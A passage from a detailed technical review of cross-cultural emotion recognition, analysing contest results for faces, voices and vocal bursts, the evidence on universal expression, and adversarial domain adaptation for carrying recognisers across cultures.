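| SclabCNU | 0.668 | 0.550 | −18% |
| HCCL (Culture winner) | 0.724 | 0.602 | −17% |
| EIHW (not ranked) | 0.736 | 0.620 | −16% |

EIHW scored highest in both tasks, but the organisers left it out of the rankings because one of its members had helped run the contest.

Every team did worse on the country-specific ratings. Listeners in the four countries may hear different emotions in the same sounds, and the models may not have fully learned the differences. The lower scores could also reflect noisier labels, since each country's average includes fewer raters than the overall average. The models also had less data for learning each country's ratings. *The ACII 2022 Affective Vocal Bursts Workshop & Competition* (2022) reports weaker baseline results for China and Venezuela, the two countries with the fewest speakers. These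 are also the two non-English-speaking countries, so it is unclear whether the weaker results come from a shortage of data or a difference in language or culture.

Some developers tried to make their models account for the speaker's country. *A Hierarchical Regression Chain Framework for Affective Vocal Burst Recognition* (2023) describes a system that learned to predict the speaker's country and the type of sound, such as a laugh or a gasp, as well as the emotion. This was possible only because the training data included labelled recordings from every country in the test.

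The Culture task therefore measured whether one system can represent several countries' judgements after training on all of them. AVEC's systems, by contrast, had no training data from the Hungarians in 2018 or the Chinese in 2019. The organisers could have set a similar test for vocal bursts by keeping all the Venezuelan recordings out of training and testing on them. The winning score of 0.602 doesn't show how well a system would do in such a test, and comparing it with AVEC's scores would be misleading because the labels and recordings are so different.

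Another A-VB result fits the psychological evidence better. In a task on arousal and valence, the baseline predicted valence more accurately, whereas arousal is usually predicted more accurately from speech. A laugh and a scream are much easier to tell apart than joyful and angry speech, and even listeners in remote societies could hear which sounds were pleasant.

### What vocal bursts mean in five countries

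The contest recordings came from a larger study, *Deep learning reveals what vocal bursts express in different cultures*, which also included India. Its first author, Jeffrey Brooks, describes it in *Hume AI Publication in Nature Human Behavior* (2023). The study's method closely resembles the one he and his colleagues used in their six-country study of faces.

A group of 8,941 people described the seed recordings by choosing from 48 emotions and mental states. Participants also imitated the seeds, producing 282,906 recordings, and another 7,879 people judged the imitations. The researchers trained a neural network on the imitations and tested it on the seeds, which were not in the training data.

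As in the face study, the network predicted each country's ratings separately, without information about which words were translations of each other. The researchers found 24 kinds of vocal burst, of which 21 had the same main meaning in all five countries and three had the same main meaning in four. Overall, the meanings were 79% preserved across countries.

The equivalent study of faces found that a shared pattern explained 63% of the variation in meaning. The two percentages may not be strictly comparable, since the face study included Ethiopia and covered different expressions. Still, these studies give no evidence that people agree more about faces than about wordless sounds. This supports the AVEC organisers' explanation that language makes emotion in speech harder to recognise across cultures, but it counts against the broader claim that facial expressions are more universal than vocal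 ones.

The shared meanings include relief, satisfaction and triumph. In the earlier experiment with the Himba, listeners did no better than chance at matching British sounds to relief, achievement or sensual pleasure. The two studies differed in both their tasks and their participants. Brooks's participants took part online, and many of them have probably heard the same films and television programmes. Those in India, South Africa and the United States also all answered in English, so their answers could be compared without translation.

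Agreement about what a sound means also doesn't show that people make it equally often or in the same situations. Kamiloğlu, Manokara and colleagues (2025), in *When to Laugh, When to Cry*, point out that researchers know surprisingly little about the display rules for laughs, sighs and groans. The imitation method leaves those rules out because participants made the sounds on request. A recogniser might identify groans of disappointment accurately but have few to identify in real conversation, if the local custom is to keep quiet.

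### From German to English press conferences

In the 2023 and 2024 Multimodal Sentiment Analysis Challenges (MuSe), teams trained models to detect humour in German football press conferences and tested them on English ones. The labelled training data contained no English recordings. Christ, Amiriparian and colleagues (2023) write in *The MuSe 2023 Multimodal Sentiment Analysis Challenge* that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously tried automatic humour detection across cultures from several sources at once.

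The German recordings show ten coaches from the Bundesliga, Germany's top league. The organisers used seven coaches for training and three for development. The test set contains about six and a half hours of recordings of six coaches from the English Premier League. For each two-second segment, models had to predict whether the coach was being humorous.

Only 6.17% of the test segments are humorous, so a program that labelled every segment serious would be right about 94% of the time. The contest therefore used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen humorous segment higher than a randomly chosen serious one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike the CCC, the AUC doesn't fall if a model's scores are all too high or too low, so a general difference in how the labels use a scale can't explain a lower AUC.

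*The MuSe 2024 Multimodal Sentiment Analysis Challenge* (2024) kept the same recordings but changed one set of face measurements. The table gives each baseline's average AUC over five training runs. The German scores are for the three coaches in the development set.

| Measurements | German, 2023 | English, 2023 | German, 2024 | English, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face, action units | 0.770 | 0.595 | 0.767 | 0.594 |
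| Face, FaceNet512 | 0.661 | 0.545 | 0.634 | 0.583 |
| Face, ViT | 0.789 | 0.748 | not used | not used |
| Face, ViT-FER | not used | not used | 0.889 | 0.805 |
| Voice, eGeMAPS | 0.684 | 0.655 | 0.672 | 0.661 |
| Voice, DeepSpectrum | 0.694 | 0.702 | 0.693 | 0.700 |
| Voice, wav2vec 2.0 | 0.833 | 0.793 | 0.832 | 0.802 |
| Words, multilingual BERT | 0.764 | 0.711 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
| Face, voice and words | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.919 | 0.864 |

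Action units, which had transferred better than the voice in AVEC, transferred very poorly here. In 2023 their AUC was 0.27 above chance on the German recordings but less than 0.10 above on the English ones. The AUCs of the simple voice measurements, eGeMAPS and DeepSpectrum, hardly changed. These results alone would suggest that the voice is more universal than the face.

Some face measurements still worked in English, though. In 2023, the score from ViT, an image network trained on ordinary photographs without emotion labels, fell about as much as wav2vec 2.0's. Its 2024 replacement, ViT-FER, was also trained on labelled facial expressions. Its score fell twice as much as ViT's but was still the highest English score of any single set of measurements. Adding the face to voice and words also improved the English result in both years, from 0.807 to 0.824 in 2023 and from 0.817 to 0.864 in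 2024, so faces carried some information about humour that the other sources lacked.

Several features of the test could have lowered the results for the face or raised those for the voice. With only seven coaches to learn from, a model may learn the habits of particular men, such as a smirk that one of them always makes before a joke. FaceNet512 is especially prone to this because its developers trained it to tell people apart. The action-unit results were also unstable, with a standard deviation across training runs of 0.055 on the English recordings and 0.009 on the German ones. The wav2vec 2.0 model had an advantage because its developers had already trained it to recognise emotion in MSP-Podcast, which is in English. BERT had learned from text in 104 languages, including German and English.

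The test set also differs from the training data more clearly in language than in culture. The six Premier League coaches come from Argentina, England, France, Germany, Portugal and Spain, and only one is a native English speaker. The German coach is from the same country as the training data, even though the test is called "cross-cultural". The others share an employer and a working language, but not a national culture. All six are men aged 47 to 57, while the German league's coaches are 30 to 53, so age may also affect the results.

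Some of the loss would probably have occurred even with new German coaches, because the organisers chose each model for its results on the development set. As a rough comparison, *Hybrid Multimodal Fusion for Humor Detection* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.897 for one entry in the 2022 contest, which tested on German press conferences. On the English recordings, the best run of the 2024 baseline reached 0.868, and the best system in *Multimodal Humor Detection and Social Perception Prediction* (Bijoy, Porjazovski and colleagues, 2024) reached 0.865. The systems differ, so the gap of about 0.03 does not measure the effect of changing language, which would have required running one system on both test sets.

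### What humour detection measures

Christ and colleagues define humour as an expression that sets up a surprising or incongruous relationship or meaning with the intent to amuse. This definition concerns the speaker's intent, which may differ from the speaker's emotion. For example, a good humour detector should pick out a bitter joke that a coach makes with a straight face after losing 4–0. A good emotion recogniser should register the grin of a coach who has won, even during a dull answer about injuries.

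A failure of action units on this task therefore doesn't show that amusement looks different in England. German coaches may smile when they joke while Premier League coaches keep a straight face, even if they all smile the same way when amused. Christ and colleagues cite research that found differences between French and American people's smiles during humour. Such a difference would make a detector trained on smiles fail in the new setting, even if people everywhere recognise a smile as happy.

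The voice's success also doesn't show that emotion sounds the same in both languages. A model could detect jokes from a pause before the punchline or a change of pace, delivery techniques that coaches might use whatever they feel. The wav2vec 2.0 measurements probably also contain some information about the words, as Christ and colleagues acknowledge, so even their score doesn't reflect tone of voice alone.

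The contest labels also combine different kinds of humour. The original annotations recorded whether a joke was positive or negative and whether the coach aimed it at himself or at someone else. For the contest, the organisers reduced these to humour or no humour, so a friendly joke about the coach's own haircut and a sneer at a journalist's question received the same label, although a system that recognises valence would have to distinguish them.

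## Do the contest results support universality?

In tests on people whose culture was new to the systems, models that used the face scored higher than models that used the voice. The AVEC organisers took this gap to reflect how people express emotion, and concluded that facial expressions are largely universal.

The organisers' baseline scores support the first step, because facial action units scored higher than every voice measure for both arousal and valence, on the Hungarians in 2018 and on the Chinese in 2019. The 2018 entries add little evidence about the face alone. Ringeval and colleagues say that "vision-only or multimodal" systems did better than speech, which groups the two kinds together. Both multimodal entries they discuss also used the voice and the words, and neither team reported to them a system that used only the face.

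### Which scores fell further

Face models were well ahead of voice models even without a change of culture. In 2018, the facial action-unit score on the German test set was about 2.1 times the best voice score for both arousal and valence. On the Hungarians, it was 1.8 times as high for arousal and 2.4 times as high for valence. Most of the face models' lead on the Hungarians was therefore already present on the Germans, and that part can't be evidence about culture.

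A fairer comparison is each model's score on people from another culture as a share of its score on Germans. In 2018, for example, the model using action units scored 0.524 for arousal on Germans and 0.436 on Hungarians, so it kept 0.436 / 0.524, or 83%. The table gives this share for the main sets of measurements. The "bag of video words" counts typical patterns of action units instead of averaging their strength.

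| Test | Measurements | Arousal kept | Valence kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to Hungarian, 2018 | Face, action units | 83% | 70% |
| German to Hungarian, 2018 | Face, bag of video words | 95% | 72% |
| German to Hungarian, 2018 | Voice, bag of audio words (eGeMAPS) | 91% | 62% |
| German to Chinese, 2019 | Face, action units | 63% | 75% |
| German to Chinese, 2019 | Face, VGG-16 | 59% | 62% |
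| German to Chinese, 2019 | Voice, eGeMAPS | 34% | 86% |
| German to Chinese, 2019 | Voice, bag of audio words (eGeMAPS) | 39% | 86% |

Facial action units kept more of their performance than the voice did on Hungarian valence and Chinese arousal, but less on Hungarian arousal and Chinese valence. If facial expressions of emotion were universal and vocal ones were not, the face should have kept more in all four cases.

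The pattern for the voice also reverses between the two years. Arousal scores held up well in Hungarian in 2018 and collapsed in Chinese in 2019, while valence scores did the opposite. Mandarin tones could explain the loss on arousal, but not why valence held up better in Chinese than in Hungarian. Neumann, in a University of Stuttgart dissertation on English and French speech, found that arousal could be predicted across languages under certain conditions, whereas valence did not generalise well. This agrees with the 2018 results but contradicts those from 2019.

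These shares have one advantage over raw scores. The organisers compared the face and voice scores with the same labels, so noisy ratings in the target culture would lower both by roughly the same proportion. Such noise might explain a low share for the face alone, but a difference between face and voice is harder to attribute to it.

The shares are also very imprecise, especially for the voice. The German test set has only 16 people, and the voice scores are so low that a small error changes the share a lot. If the German voice score for arousal in 2018 were off by up to 0.05 in either direction, the share kept could be anywhere from 76% to 115%. The same error in the action-unit score would give a range of 76% to 92%. With the Deep Spectrum voice measurements, the arousal score was higher on the Hungarians than on the Germans, so the share kept is a meaningless 236%. The two face methods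 in 2018 started from the same action units, yet their shares for arousal differ by 12 points, which is more than the 8 points between action units and the voice.

Subtracting the scores instead of dividing them changes the result again, with voice scores falling less than action-unit scores in all four cases. For Hungarian arousal, for instance, the voice score fell by 0.021 and the action-unit score by 0.088. This is weak evidence for the voice, since a score that starts near zero has little room to fall, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on the calculation.

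The best evidence for the organisers' view comes from the voice-only convolutional network that Schmitt and colleagues trained after the 2018 contest. It predicted arousal in Germans as well as the facial action units did, but it kept only 63% of that score on Hungarians, while the action units kept 83%. On valence, the network kept 40% and the action units kept 70%. This comparison is much better than the baseline's, and it favours the face. But it covers only one pair of cultures, and it is fair only if the two models had equally good recordings.

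### What each channel contained

The contest results do not support universality, because each SEWA video shows one person while its soundtrack includes both that person and the friend they are talking to. When the person on screen is listening, a face model can still use their face, but a voice model has to predict their arousal from the friend's voice.

Mallol-Ragolta and colleagues dealt with this by keeping only the stretches in which the person on camera was speaking. That left 2 hours and 7 minutes (45%) of the contest's 4 hours and 41 minutes of test conversation. In the other 55%, the soundtrack held the other person's voice or no voice at all. This is a larger handicap for audio than the noise the organisers mention.

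The researchers predicted arousal from the voice and valence from the face, because these are usually thought to be the stronger cues. The table gives the CCC of their baseline models, which they trained on all the available human ratings of Germans and Hungarians.

| Model | German | Hungarian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal from the voice | 0.142 | 0.165 | 0.006 |
| Valence from the face | 0.233 | 0.153 | 0.039 |

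Both models were nearly useless on the Chinese speakers. The face model kept 17% of its score on German speakers and the voice model kept 4%, but both scores were so low that the difference means almost nothing. Cleaning up the audio did not make the voice model transfer well.

A European-trained model can read Chinese faces to some extent. The organisers' baseline used the same 17 action units, also summarised over four seconds, and scored 0.468 on Chinese valence. The difference between this score and Mallol-Ragolta and colleagues' result must come mostly from the data and the model. They had less than half as much material, all of it from people who were speaking, which moves the mouth and may hide a smile. Their network also took the preceding 2.4 seconds of ratings as an input. In training these were the real ratings, but in testing they were the network's own predictions, so an early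 error could cause later ones.

Their other results are just as unstable. The researchers mainly tested whether one model can label recordings to train another. They trained a network to predict valence from the German conversations, used it to label the Hungarian ones, and trained a second network on the Hungarian conversations with those labels. The first scored 0.027 on Chinese valence and the second 0.246. Since the second network learned only from the first one's labels, its score, nine times as high, was probably luck. Scores for Chinese arousal from the voice were more consistent, staying between 0.003 and 0.009 in ten different training set-ups. That fits the organisers' finding that arousal in Chinese voices was hard for these systems to predict, but the researchers never predicted arousal from the face, so they can't show that the face would have done better.

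SEWA's short clips allow a cleaner comparison, though only within cultures. Kossaifi and colleagues chose moments when the person on camera was speaking and the friend was silent, and had raters judge each clip from the sound alone, the picture alone, and both together. The table gives a simple model's CCC for arousal and valence, averaged over six versions trained on one culture each and one trained on all six cultures.

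| What the raters had | Arousal, voice | Arousal, face | Valence, voice | Valence, face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 0.372 | 0.134 | 0.053 | 0.106 |
| Picture only | 0.242 | 0.293 | 0.244 | 0.319 |
| Sound and picture | 0.290 | 0.250 | 0.110 | 0.244 |

When the friend was silent and raters could both see and hear, the voice predicted arousal slightly better than the face. Among the Germans it did far better, scoring 0.694 against 0.193, whereas in the contest the face scored about twice as high as the voice on Germans. The exact figures are not very reliable, because there were only about 18 test clips per culture and the measurements differed from the contest's. But the face's lead on arousal in AVEC seems to come from the recordings at least as much as from human expression. Its lead on valence is more robust, since it held regardless of what the raters could see or hear.

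A soundtrack that mixes both speakers lowers voice scores within a culture as well as between cultures, so it explains why the face scores higher than the voice more easily than it explains a loss between cultures. It could still cause such a loss if friends influence each other differently in different cultures. A German's partner may indicate how lively the German is, because the two tend to laugh together. If Chinese friends match each other less, a model that has learned to use the partner's voice will misjudge them. Kossaifi and colleagues identified 31 episodes among the German volunteers in which one person copied the other's expression or head movement, 39 among the Hungarians and only 17 among the Chinese. In 2019, when Kaya and colleagues gave their system both people's data, its scores for predicting arousal rose for the Germans and fell for the Hungarians and the Chinese. Both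 results weakly support this explanation.

The voice scores also reflect the methods of 2018 and 2019. *Stochastic Process Regression for Cross-Cultural Speech Emotion Recognition* (Kumar T, Sanchez and colleagues, 2021) reported state-of-the-art results from speech on the 2019 contest data, using a model designed partly to handle the raters' delayed reactions. If a better model narrows a gap in scores, that gap was at least partly due to the methods rather than to human voices.

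### Six cultures and two measures

A deeper flaw in the shares kept abroad is that they compare Chinese speakers with German ones. The European-trained action-unit model scored 0.355 on Chinese arousal. If a model trained on Chinese speakers would score 0.36, the European one lost almost nothing by crossing cultures, and the Chinese recordings are just harder to predict. If the Chinese-trained model would score 0.60, the European one lost about 40%. Nobody can tell which is right, because the contests had no Chinese training data.

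The Hungarian results show that this is a practical worry. The 2019 training set included Hungarians, yet the eGeMAPS voice model's valence score for them was only 54% of its score for Germans. Its score for the Chinese, who were not in the training set, was 86% of the German score. On the development set, its valence scores were 0.405 for Germans and 0.073 for Hungarians. Some groups, or their labels, are evidently harder to predict, even for a model trained on them.

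Mathur and colleagues made a comparison that the contests lacked, between models trained on the target culture and models trained on other cultures. Using 510 of SEWA's short clips, they trained a model on each of the six cultures and tested it on all six. In 27 of the 30 cross-cultural tests, the root mean square error (RMSE) was equal to or lower than that of the model trained on the target culture, which they had expected to do better. In the other three tests, all on Serbians, the RMSE was higher by 0.01.

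The CCC shows why this result isn't strong support for universality, even though a model trained on Greeks appears to do better on Chinese people than one trained on Chinese people. The ranges in the table cover the five models trained on other cultures.

| Target | RMSE, own culture | RMSE, other cultures | CCC, own culture | CCC, other cultures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British | 0.39 | 0.35 to 0.36 | 0.06 | −0.03 to 0.02 |
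| Chinese | 0.25 | 0.21 to 0.25 | 0.02 | −0.06 to 0.02 |
| German | 0.25 | 0.22 to 0.24 | 0.01 | −0.03 to 0.05 |
| Greek | 0.31 | 0.27 to 0.30 | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.04 |
| Hungarian | 0.51 | 0.37 to 0.38 | 0.05 | −0.03 to 0.01 |
| Serbian | 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.21 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.00 |

No model had a CCC above 0.06, whether it was tested on the culture it was trained on or on a different one. None of them tracked the speakers' emotions to any useful degree, so they had no ability that could transfer between cultures. Only 8 of the 30 cross-cultural models matched or beat the CCC of the model trained on the test culture, but differences of a few hundredths around zero are too small to be meaningful.

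The errors look like those of models that give nearly the same answer every time. The RMSE of such a model depends on the spread of the target culture's labels and hardly at all on where the model was trained. The table shows this pattern, with every foreign model having an RMSE of 0.37 or 0.38 on the Hungarians and 0.20 or 0.21 on the Serbians. The model trained on Serbians had a CCC of 0.00 on all six cultures, including its own.

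The model trained and tested on Hungarians had an RMSE of 0.51. The labels run from 0 to 1, so a program that always answered 0.5 would have an RMSE of at most 0.5. The models trained on other cultures beat the Hungarian model, but that program would have beaten it too.

One possible cause is the training procedure. The researchers used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) of 0.1, a hundred times the usual default for their optimiser. Steps that large can leave a network stuck on a constant output. They also kept the same settings in every experiment. Mathur and colleagues based their conclusions on RMSE, but reported the CCCs in full and gave the low values as a reason for further work.

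The researchers also offer evidence for the face in particular. Before training each final model, they used a network to select the most useful of 792 measurements, 709 of them visual, hoping to find cues that display rules affect less. All 15 selections across the six cultures were visual, and the researchers inferred that the face was more useful than the voice. But 15 random picks would all be visual nearly one time in five.

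The measurements the network chose are odd for universal signs of emotion. Only three were action units, each from a different culture: a tightened lip for the Chinese, raised inner brows for the Greeks and a smile for the Hungarians. For the Germans, the network chose only the horizontal position of a point on the left cheek, which must depend partly on where a person sits. The only measurement it chose for two cultures was the sideways tilt of the head. If the same facial movements signalled emotion in all six cultures and the method could find them, the lists should overlap more.

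### What transfer above zero supports

The last step of the organisers' argument would fail even with perfect recordings, because faces could transfer better than voices while both vary a great deal between cultures. A claim about faces alone requires knowing how much of the score should carry over if expression is universal, and nobody has worked that out. The 63% kept for Chinese arousal could mean that about a third of the relevant expression differs, or that expression is identical and the loss comes from the raters, the webcams or the speakers' own range of emotion. For the same reason, the falls in score don't refute universality.

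Anatomy does not supply the missing evidence either. Ringeval and colleagues (2018) trace the popular belief in universal expressions partly to the facial muscles that all humans share. Shared muscles explain why people everywhere can make the same movements, but not why they should mean the same thing by them. People everywhere also have a larynx, so the argument would equally predict universal vocal expression. Later studies of vocal bursts give that prediction some support, since people agreed about laughs and gasps at least as much as about faces.

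The contests support a version of minimal universality, the claim that people everywhere can at least roughly read a face for valence and arousal, the two scales the contests measured. In 2019 a model that had seen no Chinese faces predicted how Chinese raters would judge 70 Chinese speakers, with a CCC of 0.355 for arousal and 0.468 for valence. The same models scored close to zero on liking, which is a rough check that the method doesn't produce such scores automatically. So at least some of what makes Germans and Hungarians look pleased or lively to their compatriots also makes Chinese people look pleased or lively to theirs, which would be false if expressions were arbitrary in the way that words are.

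The voice also meets this standard, though less clearly. A European-trained model using the voice scored 0.267 for Chinese valence, which is also above zero, and it could not have done so if vocal expression were wholly local.

The contests don't test the two stronger claims, which concern category recognition and production. A model can score well on valence and arousal without telling anger from fear. The results don't test production because the labels record how the speakers seemed to others, not what they felt. SEWA's volunteers filled in a questionnaire about their own emotional state after the conversation, which could help with this, but the contests didn't use their answers.

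Even the weak claim is not the only way to explain the results, because a model can transfer for reasons that have little to do with a shared system of expression. The most obvious alternative is that it relies on smiles. In a friendly chat about a tap, a smile or a laugh is probably the main thing that makes a person look pleased, and a laugh also makes them look lively. A program that measured only smiles might therefore score well above zero on both scales in all three cultures. Software also measures smiles better than most other movements. When Kossaifi and colleagues trained detectors for five action units on SEWA, the one for the lip corners scored 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the other four scored between 0.29 and 0.51. If smiles account for the transfer, the contests support universality only for smiling, where nearly everyone already accepted it, and provide no evidence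 about frowns, sneers or gasps. Researchers could test this by removing the action units involved in smiling (6 and 12) and running the baseline again.

The task is another possible explanation, because it was the same in every country. The researchers expected the tap advert to interest people in the product and bore them with the film wherever they saw it. A model can therefore rely on patterns that aren't emotional expressions. People may look more lively to raters when they are talking than when they are listening, and the action units include parted lips and a dropped jaw, so a face model can detect who is talking. A voice model can't easily do this because the soundtrack includes both people. Face models would then transfer across countries and outperform voice models, as the organisers found, even without a shared way of showing emotion.

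A recurrent network could also learn how such calls usually unfold, for instance that friends warm up after the first half-minute. Researchers could test how much this matters by scoring a model whose only inputs are who is speaking and how long the call has lasted. Any part of the action units' score that this model matches would not be evidence about facial expression.

Shared media could produce a real similarity in expression that is learned rather than inherited. Most of the Chinese volunteers were under 30, and people of that age in Beijing, Budapest and Berlin have grown up with many of the same films, video clips and habits of talking to a webcam. They may have learned to smile for the camera from the same sources. This hardly matters to a developer, since a learned smile is as easy to measure as an inherited one, but it matters a great deal for the universality hypothesis, which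 is why psychologists went to the Fore, the Himba and the Trobrianders. SEWA can't provide a comparable test, because everyone who took part needed a computer, a webcam and an internet connection.

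## Ways to carry a recogniser to a new culture

A recogniser trained on German data loses accuracy when a company uses it in a Budapest call centre. The company's options for recovering that accuracy depend mostly on what Hungarian data it has. Unlabelled recordings are cheap because the call centre produces them every day, but having people rate the emotion in them is expensive. Sometimes the company has no Hungarian recordings at all.

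### Standardising measurements by culture

The simplest use of unlabelled recordings is to standardise each measurement by culture, subtracting that culture's average and dividing by its spread. This correction made American and Japanese expression scores much more comparable in the experiment that filmed people reacting to videos. It also removes constant effects of equipment, such as a microphone that makes everyone sound quieter.

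Standardisation corrects one measurement at a time, so it can't help if Hungarians combine movements differently. It also treats the average Hungarian recording as emotionally equal to the average German one. If the German recordings are chats between friends and the Hungarian ones are complaints about phone bills, the average complaint scores zero on every measurement, and the model gives it the same rating as an average chat. Standardisation also doesn't adjust the outputs, so if Hungarian raters give lower numbers than Germans for the same behaviour, the predictions will still be too high.

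### Training a network to hide the culture

Adversarial training can learn a more complicated correction. Karas's doctoral thesis at the University of Augsburg, *Modelling affective states for transportation systems* (2025), describes a three-part version for SEWA. An encoder turns measurements of the face and voice into a list of numbers, called a representation. An emotion predictor uses the representation to estimate arousal and valence, and a culture classifier uses it to estimate which culture the recording comes from. The classifier needs only the country of each recording, so training can include recordings from the target culture that have no emotion ratings.

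The encoder learns by minimising

*L* = *λ*ₑ*L*(emotion) − *λ*꜀*L*(culture)

where *λ*ₑ and *λ*꜀ set the importance of the two parts. *L*(emotion) is a weighted sum of 1 − CCC for arousal and 1 − CCC for valence, and only recordings from the source culture count towards it. *L*(culture) is the culture classifier's error. Let *c* be 0 for a source recording and 1 for a target recording, and let *ĉ* be the classifier's estimate of the probability that the recording comes from the target culture. The error for that recording is

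*L*(culture) = −[*c* ln *ĉ* + (1 − *c*) ln(1 − *ĉ*)]

The minus sign before *λ*꜀ means that the encoder's loss falls when the classifier does worse. The classifier is trained to do better, and this opposition gives the method its name. If the encoder's output contains no information about culture and each culture has the same number of recordings, the classifier can do no better than to output 0.5 every time, for an error of ln 2, or about 0.69.

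Developers can train an encoder and a culture classifier with opposing goals in one network by placing a gradient reversal layer between them. During training, the network calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the loss (the gradient), then moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. This calculation runs backwards, from the output to the first layers. The reversal layer passes the encoder's representation forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by a negative number on the way back. The classifier's weights therefore change to detect the culture better, while the encoder's weights change to make it harder to detect.

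Suppose an encoder has a single weight, *w* = 0.5, and its only input is pitch movement, *x*, which tends to be larger in the Chinese recordings. The encoder computes *z* = *wx*, and the classifier estimates the probability that the speaker is Chinese as *ĉ* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). For a Chinese clip with *x* = 2, *z* is 1 and *ĉ* is 0.73. The gradient of the culture loss with respect to *w* is (*ĉ* − 1)*x*, or −0.54. With a step size of 0.1, ordinary training would raise *w* to 0.554 and *ĉ* to 0.75, making the culture easier to detect. Multiplying the gradient by −1 instead lowers *w* to 0.446 and *ĉ* to 0.71.

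The emotion loss affects the same weight. If pitch movement predicts arousal well in the German clips, with an emotion gradient of −0.8, the two effects together raise *w* to 0.526. If it predicts arousal poorly, with a gradient of −0.2, *w* falls to 0.466. The encoder therefore comes to rely on a measurement only if it helps predict emotion more than it helps identify the culture.

Early in training, the culture classifier's predictions are mostly random, so its reversed gradient can push the encoder in useless directions. Karas raises the strength of the reversal gradually, to 38% of its full value a tenth of the way through training and 96% halfway through. He also alternates between batches that train the culture classifier and batches that train the emotion predictor. He still found these networks hard to train.

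### What adversarial training has gained

The method can hide things besides culture. *Towards adversarial learning of speaker-invariant representation for speech emotion recognition* (2019) uses it to hide who is speaking, and *Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Speech Emotion Recognition Using Domain Adversarial Neural Network* (2020) uses it to hide the language. In *Domain Adversarial for Acoustic Emotion Recognition* (2018), training on unlabelled recordings from the test conditions consistently improved predictions on all the emotional dimensions.

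*Cross-culture Multimodal Emotion Recognition with Adversarial Learning* (Liang et al., 2019) applied adversarial learning to differences between cultures, using English and Chinese recordings, and reported significantly better results than earlier baselines. In the same year Zhao and colleagues, the Renmin team, won AVEC's cross-cultural task with an adversarial recurrent network, whose classifier averaged over a recording's time steps before estimating the culture. It is unclear how much the adversarial part contributed to the win, because the same team had won in 2018 without any domain adaptation.

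Karas trained recognisers on labelled German or Hungarian recordings, added unlabelled recordings from one other European group, and tested on Germans, Hungarians and Chinese speakers. He never trained on Chinese recordings, so the Chinese scores show whether hiding the difference between two European cultures helps with a non-European one. The table gives his best CCCs using all the labels.

| Labelled | Unlabelled | Arousal, German | Arousal, Hungarian | Arousal, Chinese | Valence, German | Valence, Hungarian | Valence, Chinese |
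|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | None | 0.627 | 0.516 | 0.471 | 0.642 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| German | Hungarian | 0.651 | 0.546 | 0.422 | 0.688 | 0.443 | 0.452 |
| German | British | 0.651 | 0.532 | 0.415 | 0.672 | 0.434 | 0.500 |
| German | Serbian | 0.659 | 0.539 | 0.395 | 0.679 | 0.454 | 0.484 |
| German | Greek | 0.660 | 0.532 | 0.411 | 0.675 | 0.455 | 0.475 |
| Hungarian | None | 0.493 | 0.521 | 0.512 | 0.480 | 0.518 | 0.340 |
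| Hungarian | German | 0.585 | 0.547 | 0.561 | 0.589 | 0.542 | 0.358 |
| Hungarian | British | 0.566 | 0.554 | 0.469 | 0.554 | 0.534 | 0.354 |
| Hungarian | Serbian | 0.594 | 0.563 | 0.461 | 0.630 | 0.537 | 0.330 |
| Hungarian | Greek | 0.595 | 0.553 | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.542 | 0.327 |

Scores on Germans and Hungarians rose in nearly every case, and Karas found the improvements statistically significant for both arousal and valence. For the Chinese speakers, he found a significant improvement only in valence. The ordinary German-trained model's score of 0.471 for Chinese arousal was unusually high compared with its average of 0.394, so the apparent fall from that score is misleading.

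The largest gain, from 0.480 to 0.638 on German valence, is misleading too. When Karas removed a quarter of the Hungarian labels, the ordinary model's score rose to 0.603, and with half removed it reached 0.612. Removing data should not improve a model that much, so 0.480 was probably an unusually low result. The averages with three quarters of the Hungarian labels seem a fairer guide. In these averages, adversarial training improved four of the six scores by 0.03 to 0.05 and left German valence and Chinese arousal unchanged.

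It is also unclear whether these gains come from bringing two particular cultures closer together. If they did, adapting to unlabelled Hungarian recordings should help most on Hungarians. But doing so left the German-trained model's valence score on Hungarians at 0.443, while adapting to Greek recordings raised it to 0.455. The Hungarian-trained model did better on Germans after adapting to Greeks or Serbians than after adapting to Germans. Scores also rose on the culture that supplied the labels, where there was no gap to close. Karas suggests that removing cultural information lets the network focus on emotion. The extra recordings, or the disturbance from the reversed gradient, may instead keep the network from memorising the habits of its 34 labelled speakers. Retraining with randomly shuffled culture labels would help distinguish these explanations.

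### How hiding the culture can do harm

Suppose people seem pleased in 50% of the German clips but only 20% of the Chinese ones, and that they smile exactly when they seem pleased. With equal numbers of clips from each culture, 71% of the smiling ones are German, so a smile helps predict the culture. The encoder could hide the culture by discarding smiles, but it would lose its best evidence of valence. It could instead sort clips into "pleased" and "other" groups and make each group equally common in both cultures. To match the German clips, it would have to add to the "pleased" group another 30% of the Chinese clips, in which people don't seem pleased.

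More data can't solve this problem. Once the representations have the same distribution in both cultures, the emotion predictor must label the same share *q* of clips "pleased" in both. Its error rate is then at least |*q* − 0.5| on the German clips and at least |*q* − 0.2| on the Chinese clips, so the two rates sum to at least 0.3. A system that classifies every German clip correctly therefore misclassifies at least 30% of the Chinese ones. On a continuous scale, the average prediction would have to be the same for both groups, so a real difference in average valence would lower the CCC.

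Adversarial training can also go wrong when the same expression means different things in two cultures. An encoder might be trained on labelled Spanish recordings and unlabelled recordings of Trobrianders, who see the gasping face as a threat. It could make the two cultures hard to tell apart by matching Spanish gasps with Trobriand gasps. The system would then report fear where other Trobrianders would see a threat. The culture classifier tests only whether the two sets of representations overlap, not whether the matched clips show the same emotion.

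In *Enforcing Semantic Consistency for Cross Corpus Valence Regression from Speech*, Chao, Lin and colleagues (2019) object that methods for aligning the features of two databases do not account for distortion in what the emotion labels mean, and that this matters most for complex attributes such as valence.

SEWA probably makes adversarial training look safer than it is. Its volunteers did the same task in every culture, so each emotion was likely to occur about equally often across cultures. If a company aligned friendly German chats with Hungarian complaint calls, the emotions would occur at different rates, and the encoder could match clips that show different emotions. The company couldn't detect this from unlabelled recordings, because the culture classifier can fail just as completely when the clips are mismatched. To check, it needs at least a small set of Hungarian ratings.

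### Using labels from the new culture

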